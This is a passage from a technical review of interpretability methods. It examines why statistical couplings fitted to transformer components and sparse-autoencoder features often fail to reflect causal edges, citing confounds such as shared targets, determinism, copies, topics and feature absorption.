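A link can be real even if it is unstable across resamples. If two features are near copies and both predict a third, the lasso may pick one in half the resamples and the other in the rest. A strict stability rule would then discard both links, although the third feature depends on at least one of the two. Merging near copies before fitting avoids this, but the fitted model can then no longer distinguish between them.

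## What a coupling means in a layered, deterministic network

Even a coupling estimated exactly, from unlimited text, may not be a causal edge. Two transformer components that feed the same later component will usually have a nonzero coupling, although neither acts on the other. Transformers also contain no random noise, which makes some couplings extreme and leaves others undefined. Using the known order of computation removes many of these errors, but it doesn't help with components that copy one another or with the way attention moves information.

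### Shared targets

Let A and B be independent components, each with variance 1. A later component adds them up, so that C = A + B + noise, where the noise has variance $v$ and stands for everything else that affects C. The correlation between A and B is zero. But if we hold C fixed, a high value of A has to go with a low value of B, because their sum must stay about the same. The precision matrix for A, B and C is

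$$K=\frac1v\begin{pmatrix}1+v&1&-1\\1&1+v&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives A and B a partial correlation of $-1/(1+v)$. For $v=0.1$ this is −0.91. The real links, from A to C and from B to C, have partial correlations of $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, or 0.95, so the false link is almost as strong as the real ones.

Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, work out what the precision matrix shows for any linear causal network. Draw the true causal graph, join every pair of variables that act directly on the same target, and then erase the arrowheads. The result is the moral graph, so called because it "marries" the parents of each variable. Loh and Bühlmann prove that the precision matrix has a zero for every pair that the moral graph leaves unlinked, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. With $b_{jk}$ as the direct effect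 of $j$ on a later variable $k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ as the variance of the noise in $k$,

$$K_{jk}=-\frac{b_{jk}}{\sigma_k^2}+\sum_{\ell>k}\frac{b_{j\ell}\,b_{k\ell}}{\sigma_\ell^2}.$$

The first term comes from the causal edge between $j$ and $k$, and the sum comes from their shared targets. A component that reads from 100 earlier components therefore adds 100 real links to the moral graph and up to 4,950 false ones.

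Shared targets can also hide a real edge or reverse its sign. Let B = 0.5A + noise and C = A + 0.5B + noise, with all noise variances equal to 1. The two terms for A and B are then −0.5 and +0.5, so the coupling is zero even though A acts on B. If the noise in C instead has variance 0.1, the partial correlation between A and B is −0.72, and an excitatory edge looks strongly inhibitory. Loh and Bühlmann assume that the terms never cancel exactly, which is reasonable for coefficients drawn at random but does not rule out a wrong sign.

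Recording more of the network can make this problem worse. Suppose C is the exact sum of 20 independent components with variance 1, and a researcher records C and some of its inputs. The unrecorded inputs act as the noise:

| Inputs recorded | Noise variance $v$ | Partial correlation, input and C | Partial correlation, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
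| 19 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 0 (limit) | 1 | −1 |

A hidden common cause has the opposite effect. Each false link it produces gets weaker as more of the components it drives are included in the data, as the neural recordings showed. Measuring every component therefore doesn't always prevent false couplings, because it removes hidden causes but adds shared targets.

### No noise and no inverse

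*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input fixes the value of every hidden variable. A component therefore looks noisy only if some of its inputs are missing from the table or a linear model doesn't fit its response.

In the example with A, B and C, the determinant of the covariance matrix equals $v$. As $v$ approaches zero, the entries of the precision matrix grow without limit, and at zero the covariance matrix has no inverse. Loh and Bühlmann's formula divides by the noise variances, so it doesn't cover the case $v = 0$.

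The residual stream is an exact sum of this kind. If a researcher records all the parts and the total, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The researcher must then alter the matrix or use a substitute for the inverse, and the couplings depend on that choice. Take C = A + B with no noise. Ridge regularisation gives A and B a partial correlation of −0.76 with $\alpha=0.1$ and −0.20 with $\alpha=1$. The pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the data don't vary, gives +0.80. It also gives A and C a partial correlation of −0.32, although A contributes positively to C. All these numbers come from the same exact covariances, so running the network on more text would not help a researcher choose between them.

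Leaving the stream out of the analysis avoids the exact singularity and preserves causal edges between neurons in different layers. A neuron in layer 3 affects a neuron in layer 20 only through the stream, so if the chosen set includes the whole stream after each layer, no causal edge between the two neurons remains.

### How determinism breaks faithfulness

Causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from observations, usually assumes faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph. Without this assumption, a researcher can't conclude that no edge connects two variables just because they are independent. According to *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai et al., 2024), deterministic relations always violate faithfulness.

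In a chain from X to Y to Z where X completely determines Y, holding X fixed also fixes Y, so Y is independent of Z given X. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, deletes the link between two variables once it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent, so it deletes the real link from Y to Z. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) notes that X and Z are also independent given Y, so the algorithm deletes the link between them too. Z is left with no links, even if it depends strongly on X.

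Li and colleagues give another example that resembles a residual stream. V3 is the sum of V1 and V2, and V4 depends on V2 and V3. Holding V1 and V2 fixed also fixes V3, so V3 and V4 look unconnected. In a transformer, the token embeddings and their positions determine every later activation, so a researcher who held them all fixed would find every pair of later components independent.

Determinism can also hide which component causes a dependence. If V2 is an exact copy of V1 and drives both V3 and V4, then holding either V1 or V2 fixed makes V3 and V4 independent, so the data are consistent with either one being the common cause.

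Li and colleagues propose searching for the graph with the fewest edges that can account for the data, instead of deleting edges one test at a time. They prove that this finds the right graph, up to the direction of some edges, if no other graph is equally sparse. But an exact search is practical only for small graphs. Their faster method limits the exact search to variables involved in deterministic relations and their neighbours. In a fully recorded transformer, that would be nearly every variable.

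Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) show in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that a linear network can sometimes be recovered completely, even with deterministic relations and hidden common causes. Their method splits the data into independent sources, which is possible if, for example, the sources are not Gaussian, and then identifies which variables passed on each source. Among other conditions, every variable must contain a source that each of its direct causes lacks. A component that only copies another does not meet this condition, and Yang and colleagues point out that if two variables determine each other, observations can never show which came first.

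### Regressing on earlier components only

Loh and Bühlmann mention that when the order of the variables is known, a much simpler method is to regress each variable on those that come before it. They call such knowledge unrealistic except in special cases. A transformer is one such case. Yin and colleagues use this regression method.

Regressing each component only on earlier ones solves the problem of shared targets. If A and B both come before C and A has no effect on B, the regression for B includes A but not C, and A gets a coefficient of zero. The regression for C gives A and B coefficients of 1 each. These results don't depend on the amount of noise in C, even when $v=0$. In the case where A does affect B, the method also recovers the edge that shared targets hid or reversed, with its correct coefficient of 0.5. Every edge has the right direction because it runs from an earlier component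 to a later one.

*Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2009) proves that, even when the order of the variables is known, the lasso finds the right edges only under stringent conditions. The adaptive lasso, which uses a different penalty weight for each coefficient, needs milder conditions.

**Unmeasured paths** still produce false edges. Yin and colleagues fit their SAE features one pair of layers at a time, usually neighbouring layers. Suppose a layer 1 component has variance 1, a layer 2 component equals it plus independent noise of variance 1, and a layer 3 component equals it exactly because the residual stream carries it there directly. Regressing the layer 3 component on the layer 2 component alone gives a coefficient of 0.5, although there is no edge between them. Adding the layer 1 component to the regression brings that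 coefficient down to zero. An SAE on the layer 2 stream may have a feature that carries the layer 1 signal forward, which would also remove the false edge, but the SAE's reconstruction error can leave out part of that signal.

Yin and colleagues argue that the surviving edges form a conservative map because their penalty filters out weak dependencies, whatever their origin. The penalty does filter out weak dependencies, but a strong hidden cause will produce a strong false edge, which the penalty will keep.

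**Copies** are harder to deal with, because recording more components doesn't help. Suppose Z, in layer 2, copies X from layer 1, and Y, in layer 3, takes Z as input. A regression of Y on X and Z predicts equally well with a coefficient of 1 on Z, 1 on X, or 0.5 on each, and the lasso penalty is the same for all three. *Mask2Cause* (2026) uses a similar example with time series to explain why causal discovery methods have to rule out noiseless copies.

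Near copies can be separated in principle, but doing so takes a lot of data. If Z differs from X by an independent amount with variance 0.0001, and Y has noise of variance 1, estimating Z's coefficient with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million independent observations. Transformers seem to contain many such copies. Yin and colleagues traced a "-self" feature through five successive layers of GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of seven Copenhagen features in an 18-layer model completing an analogy about capital cities.

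In an example from *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂, and the two effects cancel, so X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated. A regression of X₃ on both X₁ and X₂ still finds both edges, as long as X₂ also varies independently of X₁. If X₂ is unrecorded or an exact multiple of X₁, regression finds neither edge.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a very similar case in a one-layer transformer with a feature that fires on line breaks. The feature receives information about a token's position in the text both directly and through attention. When one contribution rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, and the relation explains 91% of the variance. An analysis that recorded only the position and the feature would find almost no link between them, although blocking only one path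 would change the feature's input considerably.

### Edges between tokens

Most methods from earlier sections compare components within the same row, so if each row is a single token, they miss effects that attention carries from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Some attention heads then attend to the earlier "Sally" and copy it forward as a prediction. A feature that fires on "Sally" therefore acts on a feature that promotes the output "Sally", but the two fire on different tokens, so in same-token data they may even seem to exclude each other.

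The neuroscientists' remedy of one coefficient per time lag doesn't carry over easily, because the earlier "Aunt Sally" could be eight tokens back or 800. Covering 1,000 token distances for every pair of features across two layers of 32,768 features each would take more than a trillion coefficients, and it would still treat all pairs of tokens at the same distance alike.

The sentence averages that Yin and colleagues use include effects between tokens, but mix them with everything else that links the words of a sentence. A researcher could instead use the recorded attention weights to calculate how much of each earlier feature reaches a token, and include that amount in the regression. This would replace a guess about the lag with the network's own routing, though it takes that routing as given.

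### Edges that exist only on some inputs

A single coupling per pair also assumes that one component always affects another in the same way. Suppose C equals A when a gate is open and zero when it is closed. The gate is open on 10% of tokens, independently of A, which has mean zero. With unlimited data, regressing C on A and the gate gives A a coefficient of 0.1 and the gate a coefficient of zero. But A's actual effect is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, and the coefficients don't show that the gate controls it.

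If the gate switches the sign of A half the time instead of blocking it, A's coefficient is zero too. This is a continuous version of the XOR rule, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such connections among the ways in which faithfulness fails. SAE activations are usually nonnegative, which helps somewhat. If A has a mean of 2, the 10% gate gets a coefficient of 2, so the regression detects the gate but wrongly models it as adding to C independently of A.

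Attention works like a gate with many settings. An edge from one token to another is strong when a head attends to the earlier token and absent when it doesn't. Whether the head attends depends on features at both tokens together. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. A pairwise model has no parameter for an effect that requires features at both tokens.

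### Topics

Text can also make components fire together even when the network has no connection between them. Suppose 5% of documents are about cooking, and two features each fire on 20% of the tokens in those documents and never elsewhere. Within a cooking document they fire independently. Across all the text, each fires on 1% of tokens, and they fire together on 0.2%, which is 20 times the rate expected by chance. If one feature comes from an earlier layer, regressing the later feature on it gives a coefficient of 0.19.

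Knowing the order of computation doesn't remove this false link, because the common cause is the text. Holding other cooking features fixed would remove part of it, and fitting the model only to cooking documents would give a coefficient of zero. Comparing corpora is therefore a useful check, since a link that disappears within every topic is unlikely to be a causal edge of constant strength. The check is less useful for finer distinctions within a topic, such as between bread and soup recipes, which can also produce false links.

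### Reading edges from the weights

With some simplifications, a language model's weights give direct edges without any statistical inference.

Ameisen and colleagues do this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. The researchers run a prompt, replace the MLPs with transcoder features plus an error correction, and freeze the attention patterns and the denominators that rescale the stream at their values on that prompt. The remaining paths between features are linear. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{st}$ sums all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. Some of these paths pass through attention, so the method finds edges between tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses the same construction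 and notes that these effects are exact and require one backward pass per target.

The graph's edges are exact for the simplified network, which may not compute things in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching features off in the original model and measuring the change in later features. The predicted influence, counting indirect routes, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends where it does. For "Aunt Sally", the graph shows an edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show the match on "Aunt".

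Unlike edges for a single prompt, a **virtual weight** describes how features $s$ and $t$ interact on every input, for routes that go straight through the residual stream. It is the inner product of the direction that $s$ writes to the stream and the direction that $t$ reads from it. Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so these directions inevitably overlap, and features that never fire together can have large virtual weights between them. Researchers call this interference.

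In their one-layer model, Turner and colleagues found that the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is real, and a patching experiment could detect its effect, but it only makes the model's predictions worse.

This is where co-activation is useful. Instead of using it to infer edges, Ameisen and colleagues use it to find out which of the known edges matter on real text. With $V_{st}$ as the virtual weight, they calculate the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

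$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source, weighted by how active the target is. It is zero if the two are never active at the same time, which removes weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". In the paper's examples, sorting by TWERA puts many more connections that make sense to a person near the top.

Topics can also distort this measure. For on-off features, the fraction is the probability that the source is on when the target is on. This is 0.2 for the two cooking features, compared with 0.01 for independent features that fire equally often. A virtual weight of 0.05 between the cooking features therefore scores as high as a weight of 1 between the independent ones. Ameisen and colleagues report that many extremely small weights get strong TWERA values, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that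 the results depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation. Still, a virtual weight of zero always gives a score of zero, whereas a fitted coupling can be large without any connection in the weights.

Inhibition is a more serious problem. If one feature reliably keeps another from firing, the two are never on together, and TWERA gives their connection a score of zero no matter how strong it is. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real circuit where features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". A fitted coupling could in principle detect the exclusion, but rare features would require millions of tokens. The virtual weight would then help show whether one feature suppresses the other or the two just belong to different topics.

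*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a similar score to pieces of weight matrices. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, and the score for two pieces is how well they align multiplied by how much they contribute on the same tokens. The paper ranks possible connections by this score, then checks selected ones by attribution patching and by editing the weights. Attention patterns need a separate formula, because two pieces jointly determine where a head attends and neither feeds into the other.

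Even with interference removed, the graph may not be sparse. When Turner and colleagues wrote out their small model in terms of virtual weights, its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million. They ranked the weights by estimated effect on the model's output, a measure they found quite similar to TWERA. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, and they estimate that keeping 99% of the total benefit would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. A lasso penalty strong enough to produce a readable graph of this model would leave out many connections that the model uses.

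## Coupling graphs fitted to language-model features

Researchers have fitted couplings to SAE features mainly to find features that belong together, a more modest goal than tracing how a network computes. The two main studies each fitted their graphs to features from a single layer. Features in the same layer can't act on one another, so none of these couplings can be a causal edge.

### Finding the pieces of a concept

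Bhalla and colleagues observe that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents many continuous concepts as curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. For example, its activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for temperatures lie along a line. An SAE describes activations with straight directions, so it covers each curve with several features that respond to different parts of it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives the example of one feature that fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

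Bhalla and colleagues aim to find such groups without knowing the concepts in advance. They fit their Ising model by pseudolikelihood, with one shared coupling value per pair of features, and choose the penalty with the extended BIC ($\gamma=0.5$). They then run Louvain community detection on the absolute values of the couplings. This algorithm divides a graph into groups with more coupling strength inside them than expected by chance. They use absolute values because features that cover different parts of a curve may exclude each other, which makes a strong negative coupling as informative as a positive one. Finally, they run a principal component analysis on each group's activations. If the group traces a simple shape, a few components should account for most of the variance, with a sharp drop after them.

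The first test used artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, Möbius strips and five other shapes. Each observation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with almost no noise. The TopK SAEs trained on this data had 512 features and kept only the $k$ strongest on each input, with $k$ ranging from 3 to 25.

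The coupling matrix split into clean blocks that matched the true manifolds when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. With a lower $k$, features served several manifolds at once and the blocks were weak, while with a higher $k$, the features of a single manifold split into several blocks. The best range fits the data, since the eight shapes average 2.6 dimensions each and four of them take up about ten. Researchers can't choose $k$ this way for a language model, because nobody knows how many dimensions are in use on a given token.

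This test also can't show that the couplings overcome the main difficulty, which is separating features that represent the same manifold from features whose concepts merely appear together in text. Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model to make this distinction, but they drew the four manifolds for each observation uniformly at random, so no pair of concepts was more likely to appear together than any other.

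### The test on Llama

Five measures of similarity were compared on nine features from the real model, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high values to pairs of features from the same concept and low values to other pairs. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is on given that another is, separated the three groups best. The correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them, as did the similarity between the features' directions in the SAE's decoder.

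This is a small test, with only nine features and 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept. It also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model over conditional co-activation, which needs only two counts and doesn't control for other features. The success of conditional co-activation suggests that features for the same concept often fire together, since features that excluded each other would score near zero.

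Bhalla and colleagues then applied the whole procedure to a 32,768-feature SAE trained on layer 19, with an average of 64 features active per token. It found communities for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine manifolds they had identified beforehand. It also found one they hadn't looked for, which represents degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. These examples are promising, but the paper gives no overall error rate for the communities.

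It also doesn't explain how the fit handled 32,768 features. Fitting them all together would be demanding but possible, since the coupling matrix takes 4.3 gigabytes in single precision and the optimiser, L-BFGS, keeps several vectors of that size in memory. If the fit used only a subset of features, the couplings hold fixed only the features in that subset. The number of tokens also matters, because detecting mutual exclusion between two features that fire at the average rate takes about six million independent tokens.

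The paper calls this kind of recovery possible but unreliable, because many features respond to parts of several concepts and make the co-activation signal less clear. It describes the method as "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire is developing new architectures meant to find manifolds directly.

They also compared different SAEs trained on the same layer. Individual features matched poorly across SAEs, but the shapes that groups of features traced on known manifolds matched well. A coupling between two features may therefore reflect the choice of SAE more than Llama, while a group of features is more likely to reflect the model.

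### Reading the signs

Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to classify how an SAE represents a manifold. For a group $G$ with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative couplings, they calculate

$$\rho(G)=\frac{n_+-n_-}{|G|(|G|-1)/2},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. They combine it with the size of the group. The relevant comparison is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a circle.

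| Regime | Size of the group | Features that fire on one input | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the number of dimensions | all of them | mostly positive |
| Shattering | much larger | one or very few | mostly negative |
| Dilution | much larger | an overlapping subset | mixed |

They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. On Llama's manifolds, reconstruction keeps improving as they add features well beyond the number of dimensions, which would not happen if a compact group of features spanned the manifold. They consider dilution the real problem for interpretability because the geometry is present but not coherently organised.

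Mixed signs don't always mean disorder, though. Most of their SAEs learned some features for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. Suppose an SAE has ten digit features and ten decade features, and every year turns on exactly one of each. Two digit features never fire together, and neither do two decade features, which gives 90 negative pairs. The 100 pairs of a digit and a decade are positive. Then $\rho=10/190$, or about 0.05, so the formula classifies this orderly code as diluted.

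Strict capture is also impossible for some shapes. SAE activations are normally nonnegative, so two features can reach only the part of a plane between their directions. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can cover a circle centred on zero, but up and down never fire together, and neither do left and right, so even this compact code has two negative pairs out of six.

### When exactly k features are on

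The paper interprets a zero coupling as conditional independence, which requires every on-off pattern to have a positive probability. A TopK SAE violates this condition because exactly $k$ features are normally on, so the states of all but one feature determine the state of the last.

As a result, pseudolikelihood without a penalty has no finite solution. In the 0/1 coding, give every pair the coupling $-a$ and every feature the field $a(k-\tfrac12)$. If $m$ of the other features are on, a feature's log-odds of being on are

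$$a\big(k-\tfrac12-m\big).$$

This equals $a/2$ whenever the feature is on and $-a/2$ whenever it is off, so increasing $a$ always improves the fit. In the limit, the predictions are perfect and every pair has the same extremely negative coupling, regardless of what the features represent.

The constraint also makes the sign of a single coupling ambiguous. For any numbers $u_i$, adding $u_i+u_j$ to the coupling between each pair of features $i$ and $j$ and subtracting $(k-1)u_i$ from the field of each feature $i$ leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed patterns unchanged. The changes cancel because exactly $k$ features are active in every allowed pattern, so each active feature belongs to $k-1$ active pairs. If every $u_i$ is a large enough positive number, all the couplings become positive. For four features A, B, C and D, the data can determine a combination such as $\theta_{AB}+\theta_{CD}-\theta_{AD}-\theta_{CB}$,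 in which the added numbers cancel, but not $\theta_{AB}$ alone. Interpreting a coupling's sign as capture or shattering therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

A penalty makes the solution finite. If 512 features are interchangeable apart from the constraint, each pair has a correlation of −1/511, or about −0.002. With a million observations, the standard error of a correlation is 0.001, so a lasso penalty strong enough to exclude chance links among 131,000 pairs would also exclude the links from these correlations. A penalty on squared couplings would instead leave a small negative coupling on every pair.

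But the extended BIC may choose a much weaker penalty. With 8 of 512 features on and a million observations, predicting one feature perfectly from the count of the others lowers $-2\log L$ by about 161,000 compared with a model that has no links. The extended BIC adds only about 20 for each neighbour, or 10,200 for all 511. If the candidate penalties include weak enough values, it will select a graph that links every feature to every other. The clean blocks in the synthetic test suggest that Bhalla and colleagues avoided this outcome, but anyone repeating the procedure should check the chosen penalty.

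The Llama SAE has a milder constraint because it uses BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Training batches had 16,384 tokens, so the rule fixed the total at about a million activations per batch but barely constrained any single token. The other features on a token therefore no longer determine whether a given feature is on.

Letting the number of active features vary between tokens introduces a different dependence, because every pair of features is more likely to fire together on tokens with many active features. If this count averages 64 with a standard deviation of 30, an average pair fires together about 20% more often than chance. The couplings then partly reflect whatever makes some tokens activate more features than others. A researcher could reduce this effect by adding the count to each regression, though with a TopK SAE that would just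 reproduce the fixed-count constraint.

### Lasso graphs and their null

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML 2026, keeps activation strengths and uses neighbourhood selection instead of an Ising model. It applies the method to the open SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released in *Gemma Scope* (2024). Each feature in these SAEs has its own activation threshold, which avoids the distortion in the couplings that a fixed number of active features would cause.

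An early run of the method used layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features and random web text. For each feature, it kept the most strongly correlated features as candidate neighbours. It then ran the lasso regressions on those candidates and merged the results with the "and" rule. The procedure ran 30 times on different random samples. Each time, it also ran on a copy of the data with every feature's activations shuffled independently, to show how many links arise by chance.

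| Runs in which a link appears | Links found | Links expected from shuffled data | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| at least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all links that appear in only one of the 30 runs are noise, and requiring a second appearance removes most of the chance links. About 91% of the 57,047 links that remain still appear in fewer than ten runs. Most of these may reflect real dependences, but a single run usually does not recover them.

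The 302 links found every time join 227 features. Some of these features form small groups with a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", or "which", "who" and "that" followed by verbs. Many of the smallest groups appear to be near-duplicate features. The largest connected group has 98 features, and its communities have less clear themes. Some mix legal language, code and technical terms.

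The false shares in the table estimate what fraction of links join features with no dependence between them. They can't be used to estimate how many links are indirect, because shuffling each feature separately destroys all dependence, direct or indirect.

In the chain from A to B to C, A and C match on 82% of tokens. After shuffling they match on only 50%, so a false link between them would look highly significant. The lasso would normally remove that link if B is among the candidates, and screening will usually keep B because it correlates with A more strongly than C does. But if two features correlate because of a topic that no feature tracks or a component in another layer, the false link will appear in repeated runs and never in the shuffled data.

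The method can also barely detect when features exclude each other. The early run used 200 activation samples per feature, and in 200 activations of one feature, an unrelated feature of average frequency fires only about 0.2 times by chance. Unrelated features therefore usually show no co-activations in the sample, just as mutually exclusive features do. These graphs can find features that fire together but would miss a shattered manifold, whose features exclude each other.

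The conference paper screens candidates by where features are active instead of by correlation. It compares web text with WMDP-bio, a collection of biology text from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and finds that they share some structure but each also has its own. The shared links are less likely to reflect one collection's topics. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of decoder directions explains the graphs well, so the regressions give different graphs than either measure would. Without known direct links to compare against, we can't tell how much of that difference is an improvement.

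### Tests for direct dependence

A stricter test needs false links between strongly dependent features. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) builds such a test for SAEs that learn a graph along with their features. Its artificial data have 24 known features and 32 plausible wrong answers. Four are pairs that are only correlated, with one feature active 70% of the time when the other is, compared with 8% overall. Another 12 link a feature to a distant ancestor instead of its immediate parent, and the remaining 16 include only one parent of a feature that has two. A test against a shuffled null would accept the four correlated pairs, and probably the ancestor links too.

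*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger artificial data sets with correlated features and hierarchies, in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does. Its random correlations come from a small number of shared hidden factors, so a method would be wrong to explain them as direct links between features. This makes the benchmark useful for testing how well methods handle hidden causes.

For real activations, knockoffs can replace shuffling. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the variable being predicted. If C predicts A only because both depend on B, C's knockoff will do about as well as C once B is in the regression, so the comparison gives no reason to select C. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to select SAE features while limiting the share of false selections.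 A researcher could do the same for a graph by treating each feature in turn as the target. But making good knockoffs requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, which is most of the original problem. Knockoffs also wouldn't help with hidden variables.

### Split, absorbed and duplicated features

Some dependence between features comes from how SAEs divide up concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe two such effects in *A is for Absorption*. In **feature splitting**, a larger SAE replaces a general feature, such as one for mathematics, with narrower ones for algebra and geometry. In **absorption**, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature fires instead.

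Splitting a feature into narrower ones adds links to the graph, even though the model's activations stay the same. Suppose a feature for proofs fires on half of all mathematical text, whatever the branch. With one mathematics feature, the graph has a single link, between proofs and mathematics. If the mathematics feature is split into algebra and geometry, the proof feature has links to both, and those two have a negative link because they rarely fire together.

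Holding a general feature fixed can make such exclusions much easier to detect. For example, suppose there are seven features for the days of the week, each of which fires on 0.1% of tokens, and no two ever fire together. If two of them were independent, they would fire together only about once in a million tokens, so it would take about 23 million independent tokens to establish the exclusion from their counts alone. A general feature that fires on every day name narrows the comparison to the 7,000 day names in a million tokens. Each day feature fires on one seventh of these, so two independent ones would fire together about 143 times, and finding no such cases is overwhelming evidence of exclusion. This makes couplings more useful than raw correlations for finding the parts of a concept, but it also produces very convincing false edges when the goal is to find steps of computation.

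Absorption can reverse the sign of a coupling. Suppose a general feature represents words that start with S, which make up 8% of tokens, and a narrow one represents the word "short". Without absorption, the general feature is always on when the narrow one is, so their coupling is strongly positive. With complete absorption, the general feature is never on for "short", and the coupling is strongly negative. If the general feature fires on 8% of the occurrences of "short", about the same as its rate on other words, the two look independent. The coupling can therefore take almost any value depending on the degree of absorption, even if the language model doesn't change.

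The sparsity penalty encourages a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to merge concepts that occur together into one feature. Suppose the word "short" combines two concepts whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Representing it as the sum of both takes a total activation of 2, while a single feature of length 1 along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* similarly explains feature splitting and absorption as consequences of conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE that allows too few active features also mixes correlated features into one another. In these cases, dependence between concepts has changed the features before a researcher fits any couplings.

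Duplicates distort the graph differently. Two copies are strongly linked to each other, which is probably why so many of the tiny groups in the lasso graph were near copies. They also weaken or destabilise each other's links to other features, as near copies do in any regression. Merging duplicates is straightforward, but splitting and absorption are harder to undo because the right grouping depends on how fine a concept the researcher wants. Training SAEs of several sizes and comparing their graphs would at least show which links depend on one dictionary.

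### Plain co-occurrence graphs

A simpler kind of graph links features that are active in the same places, without controlling for other features. A common score is the Jaccard index, the number of places where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used it on a biology textbook. They recorded which features appeared in each sentence, then built separate graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

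They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general prose, partly by comparing the textbook with others on history and geology. In the resulting graph, material from the same chapter occupied the same region, with smaller regions for subchapters. This grouping is less surprising because the filtering had already used how strongly each feature was concentrated in particular chapters, as the authors acknowledge.

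The Jaccard index can't distinguish a shared topic from a closer relation. Two cooking features that each fire on 1% of tokens, and together on 0.2%, have an index of 0.11. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, always together with a general feature that fires on 1%, has an index of 0.10. The second pair is much more closely related, since the rarer feature implies the general one, but it scores slightly lower because its two features differ in frequency.

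Not conditioning on other features hardly matters for a map of topics, because the map should show shared topics. Conditioning could make the map worse by removing links that a general biology feature explains. Winnicki and colleagues use a separate graph, built with a transcoder between layers 20 and 21, to study how features affect later ones.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses correlations to connect features in neighbouring layers. It finds that many features have duplicates in the next layer, probably because the residual stream carries the same direction forward. Most of the strong links in such a graph may therefore reflect information being preserved with little computation between layers.

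*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features that often fire together also tend to have similar directions, far more than they would if the directions were random. Bhalla and colleagues found that direction was a poor guide to which features share a manifold. These findings are compatible, because features for a broad subject can occupy one region while those for a single concept within it point in quite different directions.

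### Using neurons instead

If SAEs create some of the dependence, one could instead fit couplings to the model's own neurons. Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do.

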